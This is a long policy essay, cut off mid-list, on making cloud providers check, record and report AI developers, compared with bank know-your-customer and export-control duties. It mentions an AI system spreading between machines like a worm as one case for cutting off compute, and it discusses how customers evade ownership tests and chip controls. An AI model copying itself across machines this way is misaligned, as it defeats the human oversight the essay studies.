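# Governing AI through cloud providers: lessons from export controls and bank know-your-customer rules

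## Why governments look to cloud providers

A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing power in its data centres. Some of the firms that build the most advanced AI systems rent nearly all the computing power they use. A government that wants to know who is building such systems, or to stop some people from building them, can therefore legally require providers to check who their customers are, keep records of what they rent, report some of them and refuse others. The United States has already taken steps in this direction, most recently with its remote access rule of 19 November 2026, which concerns data centres that supply computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. These duties have two older models in law, the rules that require banks to know their customers and those that make exporters responsible for where sensitive goods end up.

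### Compute and how to measure it

*Compute* means the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and the chips that supply it. To train a model, software works through a huge amount of text or images and gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model predicts that material well.

Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total FLOP it used. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took on the order of 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so a single H100 would need more than three hundred years to do the same training. Ten thousand H100s would need about twelve days at full speed, and considerably longer in practice.

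The chips in a training run keep exchanging partial results, so developers put them close together in data centres, with very fast connections between them. Microsoft's May 2023 white paper, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, described a machine in Iowa that the company had built for OpenAI's exclusive use. It had more than 10,000 graphics processors, the type of chip on which most AI work runs, and each server had a network connection of 400 gigabits a second. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computing power that a dollar buys had doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference by paying for far more chips. They also need chips after training, to run the finished model for its users.

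Export law rates the chip itself by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length (number of binary digits) of the numbers it processes. The multiplication corrects for chips processing short numbers faster than long ones. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, roughly an H100, has a TPP of 16,000. If the same chip performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, its TPP is still 16,000.

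### From contract to bill

The most important form of rental for AI developers is infrastructure as a service (IaaS). *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the US government's standard definition, describes IaaS as a service in which the customer obtains processing, storage and networks and can run arbitrary software on them, including operating systems, while the provider controls the underlying infrastructure. With web-based email, by contrast, the customer uses a program that the provider runs and understands. An IaaS provider rents out raw capacity and does not need to know what the customer does with it, but it does meter use, which the NIST definition lists as an essential characteristic of any cloud service.

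Small rentals work much like hotel bookings. In June, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced that customers in its government-sector regions can reserve between one and 64 machines for up to six months, booking as much as eight weeks ahead. AWS's price list, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, includes an example in which a customer reserves four machines, each with eight H100s, for 48 hours in March 2025. AWS charges $6,041 up front for the 192 machine-hours, at $31.464 each. The customer chooses a commercial version of Linux and shuts the machines down an hour early, so AWS adds $347 in operating-system fees for 188 machine-hours. By the summer of 2026, the reservation rate for the same machines had risen to $41.528 an hour, or $5.19 per chip.

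Such a bill puts an upper limit on how much computing the chips did, though it doesn't show what they were doing. Thirty-two chips running for 48 hours is 1,536 chip-hours, or about 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP at the H100's top speed. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the government once a run reached 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would need at least 18,000 such bookings and cost more than $140 million at the 2026 rate.

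Large customers sign long contracts. CoreWeave, a cloud provider that specialises in AI chips, told investors that its customers typically reserve capacity for two to five years on a "take-or-pay" basis, meaning that they pay whether or not they use it. These commitments brought in 96 percent of its 2024 revenue, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, the average contract had lengthened to five years and the company had a $66.8 billion backlog of contracted business. A provider signing such a deal has a strong commercial reason to find out who the customer is. Customer checks are more useful for smaller deals, such as when an unfamiliar company books a few hundred chips for a month.

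### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons for thinking that governments can control compute more easily than the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

Large amounts of compute are detectable. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI put its own power capacity at 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes and roughly ten times the figure two years earlier. Building on that scale requires permits and power lines. Sastry and colleagues conceded that a determined builder might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. They also conceded that satellite photographs cannot show which models are inside a data centre, so somebody has to ask the operator.

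Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network. Published algorithms are much harder to restrict because anyone can easily copy them. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

Compute is quantifiable, as the bill above should make clear. Anyone with access to the site can count the chips, look up their speed and multiply by the hours they ran. There is no comparable calculation for a research team's talent, and citation counts are a poor measure of it.

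The last property of compute is that few firms supply it. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Ownership of the finished chips is less concentrated, but Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67 percent of business spending on all cloud infrastructure, including non-AI services, in the second quarter of 2026, according to market research reported in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*.

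Governing AI through cloud providers doesn't help much with dangerous systems that need little compute. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) gave the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human and took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of GPT-4's total. A rule that covered every model trained with that much compute would cover many harmless ones. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability, so many more developers will later be able to build what only a few large companies can build today. Heim et al. replied that a few firms will still produce the most capable systems at any given time, as long as more compute keeps improving performance. That seems right, but it limits the approach to risks that first appear in the most capable systems.

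### The provider in the middle

A government that makes rules for AI developers can use cloud providers as intermediaries, private firms through which it tries to affect the developers' conduct. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares this with air travel, where airlines verify passengers' identities, keep records on them and deny boarding in specified cases. The paper gives two ways this could make the regulator's work easier. One provider usually serves several AI developers, so there are fewer firms to supervise, and the provider can identify its very large customers from usage figures. Whether a government should make an intermediary responsible also depends on other conditions, such as whether the firm can detect the wrongdoing.

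Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for the provider.

- **Securing.** The provider protects the developer's models, data and algorithms from theft and its systems from attack. A thief who copies a model's weights has, in effect, the finished product.
- **Keeping records.** The provider stores high-level information about who used how much compute and when, so that investigators can trace an incident back to a real person or company.
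- **Verifying.** The provider checks who the customer is and tests some of what the customer says about its work, for instance whether a training run stayed below a reporting threshold.
- **Enforcing.** The provider limits or cuts off compute. The customer might lack a required licence, or its AI system might be spreading from machine to machine like a computer worm.

Cloud providers already do much of the necessary security and record-keeping, because they lose customers if their security fails and can't bill them without usage records. Verifying what customers do and enforcing rules against them, however, puts providers in conflict with the people who pay them. Heim and colleagues treated reporting to the government as a separate duty. They suggested that in many cases providers should keep the records until the authorities have legal grounds to request them, though a regulator might want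 automatic reports of very large training runs.

The scheme has a gap because some developers are their own providers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, but Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' chips. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for a little under half of the compute of five leading developers at the end of 2025. Heim and colleagues wanted the duties to cover internal use, so that a company using its own chips could not avoid them by saying it was not a customer. That would close the gap on paper, but the company would be checking itself, with no separate intermediary involved.

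### What banks and exporters have to do

A US bank must have a customer identification program (CIP), a written procedure for collecting and verifying new customers' identifying information. When the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank assesses each customer's risk, examines risky customers more closely and keeps monitoring their accounts. If it suspects a crime, it sends the Treasury Department a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR). It must also report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, even if it suspects nothing. Know-your-customer (KYC) is the common name for the duties to find out who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. These duties are part of the broader anti-money-laundering (AML) rules.

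Before a US company ships an item abroad, it must work out how the export regulations classify the item and whether sending it to that destination requires a licence. It checks the buyer against government lists, especially the Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. It must also consider what the buyer will do with the item, because end-use controls can require a licence for particular uses, such as work on missiles, even when the item would not otherwise need one. If the company sees a red flag, such as a buyer whose line of business does not fit the product, it must inquire further before going ahead. The company applies for licences to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces these controls. If BIS refuses a required licence, the company must turn down the sale.

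### Where the banking comparison came from

Identity checks for cloud customers predate the worry about powerful AI. In January 2021 a US executive order told the Commerce Department to draft rules for identifying foreign customers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), with the aim of countering hackers. Microsoft applied the idea to AI in a white paper in May 2023, a week after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress to license the most capable models. Microsoft supported him and proposed licences for data centres as well. Citing the banking principle of "know your customer", the white paper said that developers of powerful models should first "know the cloud" by using only licensed data centres. The data centre's operator would then have to know the customers using the model, but only in certain cases, such as sensitive uses. Microsoft also raised the idea that operators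 should report any use of compute that looked like a large training run. The company had an interest in these proposals, because large firms can meet a licence's demanding security conditions more easily than newcomers can, although it did say that developers should be free to qualify with their own data centres.

In October 2023 two researchers turned this into a scheme aimed squarely at whoever rents the chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, credited Microsoft with the idea and took their list of duties from the banks. Above a set amount of compute, a provider would identify the customer and its beneficial owners, ask what the compute was for, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile drawn up by the government. They suggested starting at the total FLOP of models like GPT-4, which only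 a handful of models had reached. A provider could work out the total from the chip-hours on its bills without looking at anyone's code or data. (Lennart Heim is also an author of the three 2024 works cited above, so their agreement counts for less than it might seem.)

Egan and Heim were arguing partly against a bill in Congress that would have barred all remote access from China to export-controlled chips. They reasoned that a seller cannot take back a chip sold abroad or control its use, whereas a cloud provider can monitor how much computing power a remote customer uses and shut off access at any time. A ban would give up that control and push Chinese developers towards suppliers outside American reach. They acknowledged that their approach was weakest at establishing a customer's purpose. A provider can record what a customer says it will do with the chips, but many providers promise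 their customers privacy, and some have designed services that make it technically impossible for the provider to check.

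## When it makes sense to make an intermediary responsible

An intermediary duty is a legal obligation on a private firm to find out about, report or prevent wrongdoing by somebody else, with penalties for the firm if it fails. Suppose a criminal group rents chips from a cloud provider to build hacking tools. If the state prosecutes the group, it is regulating the wrongdoer directly. If it fines the provider for leaving customers' data unprotected, that is ordinary liability for the provider's own acts. If it fines the provider for never checking who the group was, it is enforcing an intermediary duty. The provider may have had no idea that any hacking was going on. (Had it knowingly helped, the ordinary law on accomplices would do.)

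In the classic account, *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Kraakman (1986) uses *gatekeeper liability* to mean penalties on private parties who could disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. The usual examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, summarises three roles that Kraakman distinguished. A whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone monitors and influences a client over a long relationship. A bank that files a suspicious activity report is a whistleblower, and an exporter that turns away a buyer on the Entity List is a bouncer. A chaperone has to understand its client's business, as lawyers and accountants do, and a cloud provider that rents out raw computing capacity mostly doesn't, even if it has a five-year contract.

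Political scientists use a wider concept of an intermediary. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship between a regulator, an intermediary and a target. The intermediary may monitor the target, advise it or pass information back. Regulators turn to intermediaries for things they lack, such as staff on site, technical knowledge or independence from the target. Cloud providers have plenty of staff and knowledge, but their independence is more doubtful.

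A rule can also rely on several intermediaries in a row, as the remote access rule does. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in the countries concerned. So BIS supervises the supplier, the supplier has to ask the data centre's operator, and the operator has to know who owns its customers. The Chinese company whose computing BIS wants to limit is at the end of this chain and mostly out of BIS's reach.

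### Does the state need the help?

Kraakman, whom Zittrain quotes, set four conditions for making an intermediary, or gatekeeper, responsible for preventing misconduct. First, the misconduct is serious and practicable penalties cannot deter it. Second, the gatekeeper lacks sufficient reasons of its own to stop it. Third, the gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. Fourth, the law can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

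The condition about penalties holds for some cloud customers and not others. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips remotely through Amazon's cloud, although it could not lawfully have bought them. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 commentary in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that this came to light only because Reuters journalists combed through Chinese procurement documents. American penalties are little threat to a university in Shenzhen but a considerable one to OpenAI, which has a known address and a great deal to lose. An intermediary duty is therefore much easier to justify for customers whom the state cannot identify or punish than for well-known developers.

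Private incentives are weak too. Spier and Van Loo (2025), writing about online platforms, argue that judges and lawmakers have trusted market incentives too much and overlooked the money platforms make from bad actors. A cloud provider has reasons to stop customers who pay with stolen cards or attack its network, but no comparable commercial reason to find out whether a customer who pays on time has a parent company in Beijing.

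### The argument from analogy

Advocates of cloud duties usually argue from the example of banks, and sometimes from exporters. Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

1. The activity that the state wants to control must pass through the intermediary.
2. There are few intermediaries.
3. They can tell good customers from bad at tolerable cost.
4. They can refuse the bad ones.
5. The state can check that they do.
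6. The activity will not simply move elsewhere.

If all six hold, duties on the intermediary should give the state a good deal of control over the activity. The table gives a rough score for each regime.

| Premise | Banks | Exporters | Cloud providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Activity passes through them | Mostly; cash and some cryptocurrency go round them | Yes for lawful trade; smugglers go round them | Yes for developers who rent, no for those who own |
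| 2. Few of them | No | No in general, yes for makers of advanced AI chips | Yes at the top, with many smaller firms below |
| 3. Can tell customers apart | Poorly; criminal payments look like others | Fairly well for the buyer, poorly for the final use | Well for the amount of compute, poorly for its purpose |
| 4. Can refuse | Yes | Yes, until the goods leave | Yes, at any time |
| 5. State can check them | Yes, at great expense | Partly; much of the evidence is abroad | Hardly tried |
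| 6. Activity stays put | Partly; many countries have similar rules | Partly; depends on foreign suppliers | Doubtful; customers can rent across borders |

Exporters are only partly intermediaries. A company that ships a controlled chip without a licence breaks the law itself. It is an intermediary only when it must answer for what the buyer will do with the chip.

Banks score surprisingly poorly. The technology blog Interconnected, arguing for cloud KYC in 2023, counted more than 4,000 American banks, 36 of them with assets above $100 billion, against a handful of cloud companies that mattered for AI. On that count, cloud providers satisfy the second premise better than banks do. But the bank system operates with more than 4,000 banks, so having few intermediaries makes supervision cheaper but isn't strictly necessary. And if cloud providers resemble banks, we can infer at most that the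 duties would work about as well for them as they do in banking.

Most of the remaining premises concern practical questions. A customer's purpose is hard to establish, though Spier and Van Loo note that automated monitoring has made detection more feasible for platforms in general. Cutting off a customer is technically simple, but a provider may not want to do it, and a government would need inspectors to find out whether it had. A determined customer could look for a provider in another country. Banks and exporters have versions of all these problems. Cloud computing differs most from banking and exporting in the first two premises.

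### Developers with their own data centres

Money is useful only if others accept it, so a launderer with large sums eventually needs a bank or something like one. An exported chip has to cross a border. But a developer that owns its chips can train a model without any outside company handling the work.

Google and Meta have long had this option, and others are acquiring it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) tracks who owns the leading AI chips and lists one frontier developer, xAI, alongside the big cloud companies.

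Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still rents much of its computing capacity but is moving the same way. Anthropic (2025) announced that it would invest $50 billion in data centres in Texas and New York, built with Fluidstack and customised for Anthropic's own work. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reported that the company had also been in early talks to lease up to a gigawatt of capacity directly from a data-centre developer, as part of a larger effort to rely less on cloud providers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that the company's share prospectus includes plans to set up its own data centres.

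One of these arrangements is hard to legislate for. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) describes a partnership in which the Australian financial group Macquarie and GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, own and finance new American data centres while Anthropic pays rent. It is unclear whether Macquarie is then a cloud provider. A landlord supplies the building, power and cooling. If the tenant brings its own chips, the landlord can measure its electricity use, but has no chip-hours to bill and can't stop one job while leaving the others running. Heim and colleagues aimed the duties at companies that own *and* operate data centres, but in a lease the owner and the operator can be different companies. A legislator could put the duties on the landlord, who would know the tenant's name but little about its computing. Putting them on the tenant would make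 the developer report on itself. Putting them on the company that sold the chips would be closest to existing export law, but that company can't observe the chips after delivery.

How much this weakens the argument depends on what the duties are for. A company that builds on this scale is easy to notice, so governments don't need cloud providers to identify it. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers, which leaves a very large pool of chips that an unfamiliar customer could rent. Identity checks are useful there, regardless of what Anthropic builds in Texas. But if the duties are meant to make providers check what the leading developers are training, they would fail almost entirely, because those developers are the ones that can afford to leave.

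Heavy duties could also speed up the departures. Zittrain describes something similar in file sharing. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2005 against Grokster, whose software people used to swap copyrighted music, but the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of such software. The newest programs often had no central service to blame or shut down. Anthropic already has ample commercial reasons to want its own data centres, and an expensive compliance regime at its suppliers would add another.

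### Providers with a stake in the customer

Having only a few large providers makes supervision easier, but it also means that the same companies have several roles. Google is the clearest case. Epoch AI notes that Google's chips serve Google DeepMind, the company's other internal work and outside cloud customers. One of those customers is Anthropic, which competes directly with Google and is partly owned by it.

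*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch 2017) observes that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor. Banks usually depend only mildly on any one client, since a large bank that closes a launderer's account loses the fees from one account among millions. A cloud provider that cut off a leading AI developer would lose one of its largest contracts and, if it had invested in the developer, part of the value of its stake. But a provider with its own AI models could also use its monitoring duty as a pretext to question a rival about its training runs or delay its access to chips. An outsider would have trouble telling whether these conflicts of interest had made a provider too lenient or too strict.

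Even the basic facts about these relationships are hard to establish. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in the financial newsletter *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November with its partners' filings to the US securities regulator. It counted 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, only four of which were named in both sides' filings. Amazon, which is both a supplier and an investor, holds notes (a form of debt) issued by Anthropic, and the two companies' valuations of those notes differ by $15.7 billion. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai but doesn't name it in the prospectus. There may be innocent accounting reasons for all of this, but a supervisor judging a provider's independence would need the power to demand information beyond the public filings.

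Monitoring has failed in other industries where the target paid the monitor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated, and they failed badly. Accredited private auditors certified a Karachi factory building shortly before a deadly fire there in 2012. *Enriching the RIT framework*, by Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, stresses that it matters how intermediaries are selected and who selects them. In cloud computing, customers select the provider and can choose whichever one asks the fewest questions.

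American auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit. Barring cloud providers from owning shares in their AI customers would undo much of the AI industry's financing, so Congress seems unlikely to pass such a ban. Conflicts of interest do the most harm when the duty to report depends on the provider's own suspicion, so a more practical answer is to leave the provider little to decide. Banks must report large cash transactions, and providers could similarly be required to report every rental above a set size.

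Tuch examines a proposal by the legal scholars Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels that borrows from anti-money-laundering rules. Lawyers, investment banks and other gatekeepers would have to report any suspicion about a client to a regulator, and those that reported in good faith would be immune from later lawsuits and penalties arising from what they reported. Because suspicion alone triggers the duty, a gatekeeper has to act early, before it grows too close to the client. Tuch supports the idea but finds the immunity hard to get right. If the immunity is narrow, reporting can leave a gatekeeper worse off, because the report proves it noticed a red flag. But a gatekeeper with broad immunity can file its report and stop looking. Cloud providers could face the same difficulty under the remote access rule, where liability depends on knowledge and a provider's own report might be the best evidence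 that it knew.

Cloud KYC also carries a political risk. Interconnected favoured it but warned that the compliance burden would entrench the largest providers. If so, the supervisor would have fewer providers to watch, and each would be more entangled with its customers.

### Regulating the developer instead

Tuch's more basic objection is that a gatekeeper duty is worth having only if combining it with direct liability deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. He thinks this is very hard to show.

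Direct regulation looks like a good fit for the leading AI developers. A developer knows what it trained the model on, what the model did in tests and which safeguards it left out, while a cloud provider knows almost none of this. A duty on the developer applies equally whether it rents or owns its chips, and the penalty falls on the company that made the decision. The European Union's AI Act places duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for developers of the most capable models.

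Asking the same questions through a provider can add very little. Under a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, cloud providers would have reported on foreign customers' large training runs, including the customers' cybersecurity practices. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected providers to get much of that information from the customers themselves, in which case the government would have received the customers' own accounts second-hand.

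Regulating developers directly has two weaknesses, and an independent provider helps with both. Direct regulation misses developers that the regulator doesn't know about or cannot reach. It also relies on self-reporting, and Heim and colleagues warn that developers have growing incentives to obscure the results. They criticised the then-proposed AI Act and the 2023 US executive order for lacking robust spot checks. They suggested adding provider duties to developer rules, since regulators can check a developer's declarations against usage records.

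Allison and Triolo sketched a version that requires less of the provider. Developers would report to their own national governments, which would share selected information with each other, and American cloud companies would only confirm that the developer had filed its report. This would keep sensitive details of foreign companies' work from routinely passing to the US government. Confirming a filing also seems better suited to a provider's limited knowledge than assessing a model's dangers.

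### Building the control into the chip

The other alternative is to change the technology so that it enforces the rule itself. Zittrain calls this a "technological gatekeeper" and traces the idea to Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who argued that code can constrain people much as law does. Zittrain predicted in 2006 that as intermediaries disappeared from the internet, governments would press programmers to write software that someone could recall or alter after users obtained it. Proposals for AI chips follow the same logic. For example, a chip might have to prove its location at intervals, or stop working unless its owner renewed a digital licence. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips.

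A control built into the chip is attractive because it would cover data centres that developers own as well as those they rent, and it would keep working if the chip were resold abroad. It also would not depend on the honesty of a cloud provider with billions invested in its customer.

The obstacles to technical controls on chips are mostly physical. Chips already in use were not designed for such controls, and replacing them takes years. Owners have the hardware and plenty of time to tamper with it. A remote switch-off would also attract hackers, and foreign buyers might prefer chips that the US government can't disable. Lessig himself worried that overeager regulators would use technical controls bluntly and disrupt legitimate activity.

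Location checks also solve a different problem from the one that led to the remote access rule. They could expose chips smuggled into a country they should never have reached. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the concern behind the rule as remote computing through data centres in third countries. The chips in such a data centre may be in the country listed on their export papers. If a customer in Shenzhen is using a chip in Malaysia, a location signal only confirms that the chip is in Malaysia, so somebody has to ask the company that runs the data centre where the customer is.

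## Identifying the customer and its owners

Before a cloud provider can find out where a customer is based, it has to know who the customer is. Banks have the most detailed routine for this. Congress directed the Treasury in section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 to set minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens an account, and the Treasury issued its rules on customer identification programs (CIPs) in 2003. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal for cloud providers has much the same design.

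### What a bank asks a new company

When a company with no history asks a US bank for an account, the bank collects its name, physical address and identification number, which for an American company is its taxpayer number. The bank then has a reasonable time to verify these details. It can use documents, such as certified articles of incorporation or a business licence, or other means, such as a credit bureau or a reference from another bank. The legal standard is a "reasonable belief" that the bank knows the customer's true identity. The bank's written program must also cover what happens if verification fails, including when to refuse an account or close one already open. The bank keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

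A bank can check all of this and still not know who is behind the company. Since 2018, banks have therefore also had to identify a company's beneficial owners. These are any individuals who own at least 25 percent of it, so at most four people, plus one person who runs it, such as the chief executive. The bank checks each person's identity much as it would check an individual customer's, but a passport doesn't show whether someone owns a third of the company. The bank may take the company's word that these are the right people, unless it knows of something that casts doubt on the answer.

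The bank then rates the customer's risk. There is no official formula, but banks usually look at the customer's line of business, the countries it deals with and the payments it expects to make. A bakery with one shop gets a low rating, while a trading company that expects large transfers from offshore centres gets a high one. The bank may ask a risky customer where its money comes from and review the account more often. The rating also gives the bank a baseline for later activity. If the bakery starts receiving millions from abroad, the bank may have to file a suspicious activity report.

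For a few types of customer, the law prescribes extra checks. When a US bank holds an account for a foreign bank, it must assess the foreign bank's defences against money laundering. If the foreign bank is in a high-risk category, for instance because it operates under an offshore licence, the US bank must also find out whether other foreign banks are using the account through it, a practice bankers call nesting. The cloud equivalent of such a bank is a reseller, a company that rents computing power from a provider and rents it out to customers the provider has never dealt with.

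A company's identity, ownership and purpose are separate facts that need different evidence. Identity is the easiest to establish because governments issue documents that prove it. Ownership is harder because a registered shareholder may have privately agreed to hold the shares for somebody else. Purpose is the hardest because a customer can state it truthfully and later change its mind without leaving any record. "Know your customer" covers all three, so people can easily assume that a provider with a good identity check also knows the customer's ownership and purpose.

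### How easy it is to hide behind a company

The best evidence on ownership checks comes from an experiment by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, described in their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards required these firms to establish who their customers were, normally from certified copies of identity documents.

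The researchers varied the emails at random to see what made the firms more careful. Some of the invented customers came from low-risk countries such as Norway. Others should have caused alarm, such as a consultant in government procurement from a country known for corruption. Some emails mentioned the international rules, and some offered extra money to avoid the paperwork.

Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. Firms in the United States and Britain did worse than firms in the traditional tax havens, which had been under foreign pressure to reform. Reminding firms of the rules did not improve compliance. Offering them extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

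These figures are shares of replies, and some of the firms that didn't reply may have been turning the customer away. The researchers also didn't buy the companies, so a few firms might have asked for documents later. Even so, a customer willing to send a dozen emails needs only one careless firm. For cloud providers, the result suggests that a certificate of incorporation is weak evidence of who is behind a customer, because the firm that arranged the certificate may never have asked. The result also shows how small commercial intermediaries behave when nobody inspects them, and cloud resellers are often such intermediaries.

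One remedy is for companies to report their owners to the government. Congress ordered a national register of beneficial owners in the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, and companies began filing in January 2024. A company had to name everyone who owned at least 25 percent of it or exercised substantial control over it, with exceptions for large operating companies and various regulated businesses. The Treasury expected around 32 million existing companies to file.

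In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. Only foreign companies that register to do business in an American state still had to report, and they did not have to name American owners. A Delaware company with a single owner in Beijing therefore does not have to report that owner. The ownership register would have been of limited use to cloud providers anyway. It was closed to the public, and Congress let banks consult it with the customer's consent but did not extend this access to cloud providers. Cloud providers have to ask the customer or pay a commercial data company, and neither method reliably identifies an owner who wants to stay hidden.

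### When an owner counts

American law has several rules for deciding which of a company's owners matter, because the rules serve different aims. The 25 percent rule for banks is meant to identify the people behind a company. Sanctions and export rules are mostly meant to determine whether a company belongs to someone already on a government list.

The Treasury's sanctions office treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, even if the company itself is not on any sanctions list. Two blocked shareholders with 30 and 20 percent are enough. Indirect holdings also count. If a blocked person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, then B is blocked too. This is because A is itself treated as blocked, so its full 50 percent holding in B counts, rather than the 25 percent found by multiplying the two shares.

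Export law long had a much weaker test for companies related to those on the Entity List. The restrictions covered a listed company's branch in the same country, even under a different name, because the branch was legally the same company. They did not cover a subsidiary, which was "legally distinct," unless BIS listed it separately. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could avoid the restrictions by forming new foreign companies, which BIS then had to spend time finding and listing. Its affiliates rule of September 2025 automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies, again adding their holdings together.

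The rule moved much of the work from BIS to exporters. They had to find out who owned the other parties to a sale, and could be liable for an unlicensed export even if they made an honest mistake. The government's searchable list of restricted parties was no longer complete, because it did not name the newly covered subsidiaries. A significant minority stake held by a listed company, or directors shared with one, became a red flag. If an exporter knew that a listed company owned part of a buyer but couldn't determine how much, it had to resolve the question, find a licence exception or apply for a licence before shipping.

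The affiliates rule was in force for six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, so the "legally distinct" test applies again for now.

| Test | Whose ownership matters | Threshold | Adds holdings together? | Does control count? |
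|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rule | Any individual | 25 percent | No | Yes; the bank must name one person who runs the company |
| January 2024 cloud proposal | Any individual | 25 percent | No | Yes; anyone with substantial control |
| Treasury sanctions | Blocked persons and companies | 50 percent | Yes | No |
| BIS affiliates rule (suspended) | Companies on the Entity List and some other listed parties | 50 percent | Yes | Only as a red flag |
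| BIS "legally distinct" test (current) | None; a separate company must itself be listed | None | No | No |

An ownership threshold set at a clear percentage is easy to apply but also easy to avoid. A listed company that owns half of a subsidiary can get below the threshold by selling two percent to a friend. A control test would in principle catch this arrangement, but the firm doing the checking then has to judge who really controls the subsidiary, usually from documents the customer supplied. Morrison Foerster noted that the remote access rule instead depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

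### Commerce's proposal for cloud providers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, on foreign cloud customers, in January 2021, the day before he left office. The order responded to a common hacking tactic. Chinese and Russian hackers rent servers from American companies so that their attacks appear to come from inside the United States, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*, and the National Security Agency may not monitor American networks. When Commerce asked for comments that September, it learned that providers had no standard practice, though most asked for an email address and a means of payment. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added checks by foreign resellers and reports on AI training. Commerce combined the two orders in one proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional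 Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. A US provider of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) would have had to do the following:

1. Establish whether each new customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, the rule's other requirements do not apply to the account.
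2. Collect the name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and internet (IP) addresses of every foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner.
3. Verify their identities before opening the account, to the same "reasonable belief" standard that applies to banks.
4. Follow a written procedure for refusing, restricting or closing accounts when verification fails.
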